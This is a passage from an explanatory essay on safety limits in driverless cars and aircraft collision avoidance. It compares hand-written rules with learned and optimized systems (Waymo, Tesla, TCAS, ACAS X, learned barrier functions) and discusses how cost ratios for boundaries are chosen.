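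The second case led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued service on city streets.

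A car that steers around patrol cars has presumably detected them as obstacles, but these cars apparently didn't recognize that police cars across the lanes mean the road is closed. A minimum gap or a stopping-distance formula wouldn't have helped, because the cars could have obeyed both while driving into the closure. Engineers could write a rule against entering closed roads, but a car would still have to recognize a closure from cones, signs or the way police cars are parked, which is a task for learned perception. The cars' behaviour alone doesn't establish whether such a rule was missing, badly written or never triggered, and no public explanation settles the question.

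The cars had a good record on city streets in the IIHS study, but they did not drive on highways, so the results were little indication of this problem.

Tesla's rolling stops came from a feature of its supervised driving software. Until early 2022, the feature let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to NHTSA's recall documents, it worked only if the speed limit was 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the feature in a recall of about 54,000 cars.

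In this case engineers had written a rule that contradicted the law, so the car could break the law without a perception failure or a bad habit learned by a network. The rule matched how many people drive, a habit that Tesla reportedly had to remove from its training data later. The self-play planner in Tartu developed similar behaviour without human examples. It had no penalty for failing to stop, and in 62 percent of its stop-sign violations it had no other vehicle to deal with.

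Drivers and Tesla's engineers found that a full stop wastes time when nobody is coming, and a network trained from scratch learned the same thing. The law requires a full stop anyway, partly because a driver may be wrong that nobody is coming. Tesla's rule let the car roll when it detected nobody, so a pedestrian the cameras missed would also have lost the protection of the stop. The Tartu planner failed to stop and created a dangerous situation in 14 percent of its violations.

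### Learning and limits in the same car

In simulation, researchers can remove one part of a driving system and see what happens. Le Large and colleagues did this with Mosaic.

| Version of Mosaic | Collisions in 1,118 scenes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no safety check | 40 | 92.8 |
| Written planner with the check | 17 | 92.4 |
| Learned planner with the check | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the check | 16 | 94.2 |

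The check assumes that everything nearby will keep moving at its present speed, rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds, and brakes hard if no path is left. This simple check prevented most of the collisions with each planner, while combining the planners improved the driving score but did not make crashes less frequent. These results are among the clearest measurements of what a written limit adds to a learned planner, though ten of the 16 remaining collisions were artefacts and the planners had perfect information about the road.

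Nobody can responsibly repeat this experiment on public roads, because it would require running driverless cars with their safety checks switched off. Waymo's record reflects a combination of learned driving, a checking layer, detailed maps, lidar and carefully chosen streets, any of which could account for much of the 82 percent. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of the limits either, even with complete mileage data, because the companies also differ in sensors, maps, supervision and where they drive.

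Knowing how often Waymo's layer rejects a path would help only a little. Some of the rejected paths would have been harmless, and the planner might have corrected others a moment later. The layer also uses learning, so not all of its interventions can be credited to written rules.

Waymo could replay those moments in simulation with the layer switched off and count the crashes that follow. The count would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers and pedestrians reacted, but this would be the closest a company could come to running Mosaic's experiment on real traffic. Until then, the road record supports the combination of learning and limits. It doesn't prove the data advocates' claim that the limits are unnecessary, or establish how many of the avoided injuries their opponents can credit to the limits.

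## How good the experts' boundaries are

Driverless cars combine written limits with learned driving, so their record doesn't show the effect of the limits alone. Aviation allows a more direct comparison. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. For decades, it followed rules that experts had written by hand. Engineers have since built a successor whose advice comes from computer optimization, and they have tested both systems in the same simulated encounters.

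### Rules for the last minute

The older system is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The US Congress required such a system after two collisions in California, in 1978 and 1986, killed 226 people (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

TCAS extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines and estimates how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance fall below certain thresholds, it works out where a standard climb and a standard descent would lead, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the gentlest advice in that direction that leaves a required gap. In an example in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues,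 2025), the required gap is 400 feet. Stopping the climb would leave too little room, so TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute rather than the stronger option of 2,500.

These rules work well. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both pilots follow its instructions. Jet airliners now collide about once in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970, though better air traffic control also contributed to the decline.

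However, the rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years, though it contained only a few changes. Engineers measure such changes by the risk ratio, the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. In a near collision, two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) used 500,000 simulated encounters and found that version 7.1 lowered the ratio from 1.61 to 1.59 percent when both pilots obeyed the system, with much larger reductions in some other cases.

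### Working back from a collision

The successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers. Engineers produce the table for airliners as follows:

1. They describe each situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advice already in force, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
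2. They write a model that gives the probability of each possible next situation after each piece of advice. In this model, the other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random, and pilots vary in how quickly they respond.
3. They set costs, with a very high one for a near collision and much lower ones for issuing advice, strengthening it or reversing it.
4. A computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each situation, it calculates the average future cost of every permitted piece of advice and stores the results.

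A small example with invented numbers shows the last step. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1,000 and any advice has a penalty of 1. The aircraft are at the same altitude, one step before they meet. Without advice, they have a 30 percent chance of a near collision, for an average penalty of 300. Advice to climb cuts the chance to 2 percent, for an average penalty of 21, including 1 for the advice. The computer gives this situation the lower penalty, 21.

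One step earlier, the aircraft are equally likely to drift safely apart or end up in that situation, so waiting costs 10.5 on average. Climbing at once leaves a 0.9 percent chance of a near collision and costs 10 in total, so the system should climb. But if disturbing the pilots with advice costs 4 instead of 1 and the chances stay the same, waiting costs 12 and climbing at once costs 13, so the system should wait.

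Kochenderfer and colleagues say that the real problem can involve up to 10 million situations, but a desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes. In flight, the system checks the table once a second. Its sensors can't determine the exact situation, so it averages the cost of each possible advisory over the situations that fit the measurements, weighted by likelihood, and chooses the one with the lowest average.

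The optimized table surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table, unlike TCAS, often delays its advice until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because early advice might be wrong.

The optimization also carries over any mistakes in the model. A simplified version assumed that pilots always took exactly five seconds to respond, so the computed table gave no advice in the last five seconds, even though a quick pilot might still have escaped. The model for the actual system allows for a wide range of delays.

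### Fewer near collisions and fewer alarms

Holland and colleagues tuned ACAS X over 15 months and compared it with TCAS in millions of simulated encounters. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, tested a later version for airliners, ACAS Xa, on encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours and published the results in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022).

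| Simulated test | Collision risk compared with TCAS | Alerts compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, 2012 | 47% lower | 40% fewer |
| After tuning, 2013 | 59% lower | 50% or 59% fewer |
| European test, 2022, pilots obey | 16–24% lower | about 60% fewer |
| European test, 2022, one pilot doesn't obey | about 47% lower | – |

Both figures for alerts in 2013 come from Holland and colleagues, who give different numbers in different places. The tests used different versions of ACAS X and different encounters, so the smaller safety gain in 2022 doesn't mean the system had become worse.

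TCAS still did better in some situations. For example, EUROCONTROL found it more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. TCAS also issued advice in 97 percent of very close encounters, compared with 85 percent for ACAS Xa. In the encounters without advice, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety.

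The risk figures come from simulation alone, because aircraft in flight tests had to stay too far apart to measure the change in collision risk. Both systems were simulated on the same encounters, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the estimate of either system's absolute risk. According to Katz and colleagues, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, which helped engineers correct their simulations and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. A nine-month trial across the United States then led to changes in the traffic warnings and the tracking software.

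Regulators have accepted this evidence. The European Union (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or version 7.1 of the TCAS logic. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa is now replacing TCAS on airliners.

### What the experts still supplied

ACAS X is evidence against hand-written rules, but not against expert-specified boundaries in general. Experts chose the quantities that describe an encounter, wrote the model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and set the costs. They also kept TCAS's list of permitted advice and added adjustments for requirements the model couldn't easily express, such as not telling a pilot to descend when the aircraft is low. Recorded data had a narrower role. Nine months of American radar tracks went into the model that generated the safety test encounters, and replays of more than 100,000 real TCAS alerts helped the engineers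 judge whether the new advice was acceptable.

The experts' first choice of costs was poor. Holland and colleagues report that the first version they tuned reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it switched between climbing and descending ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite, effectively banning it. The system then reversed its advice about a third as often as TCAS.

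It took nine rounds of such changes, and experts examined hundreds of encounters one by one. They could recognize bad advice but had not known in advance which costs would prevent it, as Dreyfus would have expected. The experts' aims held up much better than their rules for achieving them, and a computer could find better rules only after people had stated those aims precisely.

### Missing cases, false alarms and faulty measurements

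Written boundaries often fail because nobody thought of a case. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing TCAS's instruction to the second crew would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules didn't allow it. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

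Optimization doesn't prevent such omissions. The 2012 version of ACAS X issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways because its developers hadn't included those approaches in the model. A gap can also lie outside the system. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS worked as intended when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, but the version of ACAS X for helicopters was not yet in use.

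A boundary can also be too cautious to be useful. More than 80 percent of the TCAS alerts that Holland and colleagues examined occurred during normal operations. About half came from aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically, which is legal when pilots can see each other. TCAS always issues an alert for two level aircraft that far apart, but ACAS X doesn't.

Pilots don't always follow collision-avoidance advice. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites an analysis of 80,955 American encounters in which TCAS first advised a climb or descent. Excluding parallel approaches, pilots responded in only 62 percent of them. In a separate survey, the most common reason for not following advice was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. This suggests that an overcautious boundary can be dangerous,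 though it doesn't prove that needless alerts teach pilots to ignore real ones. In the Dutch study's simulations, pilots' failure to respond affected risk far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa did.

Some boundaries depend on quantities that sensors can't measure precisely enough. The definition of a near collision uses a vertical threshold of 100 feet, but the Dutch study notes that the standards for both systems allow altimeter errors of up to 135 feet at sea level and 285 feet at 40,000 feet. Two aircraft could therefore appear to be safely apart when they are not.

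Small sensor errors can also change the advice. The study simulated one encounter 20 times with different sensor errors, with only one of the two pilots following the advice. With TCAS, the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart in one run and 53 feet apart in another, because the errors triggered different advice. Thirteen of the 20 runs with TCAS ended in a near collision, compared with five with ACAS Xa.

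In encounters where aircraft changed their rate of climb or descent, however, sensor errors added more risk for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. The study suggests that engineers may have tuned the new system without consistently including these errors, while the cruder TCAS rules depended less on exact measurements. A boundary optimal for a model can perform poorly when the model leaves something out, whether an expert or a computer set it.

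### Conditions that confuse a network

A system's operational design domain is an expert-specified boundary too, usually written in terms of weather, road type and time of day. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up* that such a description may not match what is difficult for a network. Their example is a photograph of street art on a building, which an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. The scene could easily fall within a domain of dry roads in daylight. Fog, which is difficult for people, may not be difficult for a network in the same way.

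Ryan and McDermid think that refining the human description and adding training data would fill a few gaps at best and could create false confidence. They propose examining the trained network to find out which conditions it handles badly, describing them in terms safety engineers can use, and adding protection where the danger is serious. They aren't sure this is feasible. Retraining could also change which conditions are hard for the network, so engineers might have to repeat the work after every update.

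One misread mural is weak evidence about how often the two boundaries differ. But the argument is sound in principle and explains why a car can fail on a clear day in a district its operator has approved. The human description is still useful, because an operator can check whether it is snowing before sending a car out but can't check whether the car will pass a confusing mural.

### Drawing the domain from data

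Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, built a domain from recorded situations instead of an expert's description. Each recorded situation gives nearby ones a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. To combine the scores a, b, c and so on, the method calculates:

total score = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)…

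Two recorded situations that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give a total of 0.8. A new situation belongs to the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using recordings they had held back, so that the domain would wrongly exclude about 10 percent of situations like those in the recordings.

They tested the method on data from early research versions of ACAS X, for which they already knew the correct domain. More than 99 percent of the test situations that the method accepted belonged to the domain. But it accepted only 59 percent of the valid situations for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain.

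This caution helps where the data have a gap. The researchers removed one region from the vertical data and tested points from that region. The simplest alternative, a shape stretched tightly around all the remaining points, wrongly accepted 55 percent of the test points. The new method accepted 4 percent, and less than 1 percent after the researchers gave it examples of situations to exclude.

The more serious limitation is that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that any unsafe condition in the recordings stays inside the domain unless somebody marks it as excluded. For example, a domain built from British motorway traffic would include speeding. The researchers present the method as a supplement to expert knowledge, and it is probably most useful for showing engineers which parts of their written domain nobody has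 tested.

### Learning the barrier

Other researchers have tried to learn the control barrier function that a safety filter uses, partly because hand-written ones are often too cautious. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) describes a simulated object with a speed limit of 3 and a hand-written barrier that limits it to 2. The researchers trained a network to correct the barrier and recover more of the safe range. To find out what lay beyond the limit, they simulated dangerous actions with an equation for the object's motion, so the method depends on that equation being accurate. They tested it only in simulation.

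*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) uses real recordings of a small robot driven by hand around pedestrians. The 40 minutes of data consist of about 15 minutes of successful runs and 25 minutes of deliberate failures. A collision is clearly unsafe, but the moments before it are harder to label, because a better driver might still have avoided the collision. The researchers therefore left the last nine steps before each failure, a little over a second, unlabelled.

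During training, the method labels a moment safe if the robot has an action that would lead to a situation the network classifies as both safe and similar to its training data. Otherwise it labels the moment unsafe. The situation must be similar to the training data because the network's safety classification of an unfamiliar situation may be worthless.

| Controller | Successful runs out of 30 |
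|---|---|
| New learned barrier | 28 |
| Standard learned barrier | 14 |
| Three conventional controllers | 24, 24 and 26 |

The new method's gain over the standard learned barrier is large, but its two-run lead over the best conventional controller could easily be chance. All its failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways not found in the recordings. Yu, Farrell and colleagues say they weren't aiming for a complete guarantee of safety.

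People still defined what counted as a failure and supplied the equations for the robot's motion. The experiment also depended on failures being low-risk. The robot's top speed was 0.22 metres per second, much slower than walking, so the researchers could record 25 minutes of failed runs around people. They could not safely do the same with a car at 70 mph.

### One percent and ninety-nine

Even a perfect model of what will happen doesn't determine where a boundary should be. Suppose a car detects a shape that might be a person. Braking for nothing does 1 unit of harm, and failing to brake for a person does 99. For simplicity, assume that braking when it is needed always prevents the harm and does none of its own.

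If the probability that the shape is a person is p, braking costs 1 − p on average and driving on costs 99p. The car should brake when 99p is greater than 1 − p, which means:

p > 1/(1 + 99) = 1 percent

Data can be used to estimate p, the probability that a shape is a person. If 40 of 2,000 similar shapes turned out to be people, p is about 2 percent. The car should then brake, because treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm sets the threshold at 1 percent. Ten times as many examples would make the estimate of p more precise, but they wouldn't establish that 99 is the right ratio. A ratio of 9 would raise the threshold to 10 percent, so the car should drive on, while a ratio of 999 would lower it to 0.1 percent. The ratio is somebody's judgement, as the costs in ACAS X were.

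Advocates of learning can reply that people's past choices reveal the ratio. If doctors order a further test whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 2 percent, they treat a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless test. A model could infer this ratio from their records without anyone having to specify it.

The inference works only if the doctors know the true probabilities. Suppose a driver brakes only when the real chance of a collision reaches 5 percent. If he judges the chance correctly, he treats a collision as 19 times as bad as needless braking. If he believes the chance is only 1 percent, he underestimates the danger but treats a collision as 99 times as bad. Recordings of his driving would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal which is true. A machine that adopted the ratio of 19 might be copying his misjudgement instead of his values. Even a driver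 who judges the risk correctly may give too little weight to harm to other people.

Asking people to choose between stated risks avoids having to guess what they believed the risks were. Katz and colleagues mention methods for inferring how stakeholders in collision avoidance want to balance safety against needless alerts. The stakeholders they name include regulators, possible vendors and pilots' associations, but not passengers, who could die in a collision and would hardly notice a false alarm.
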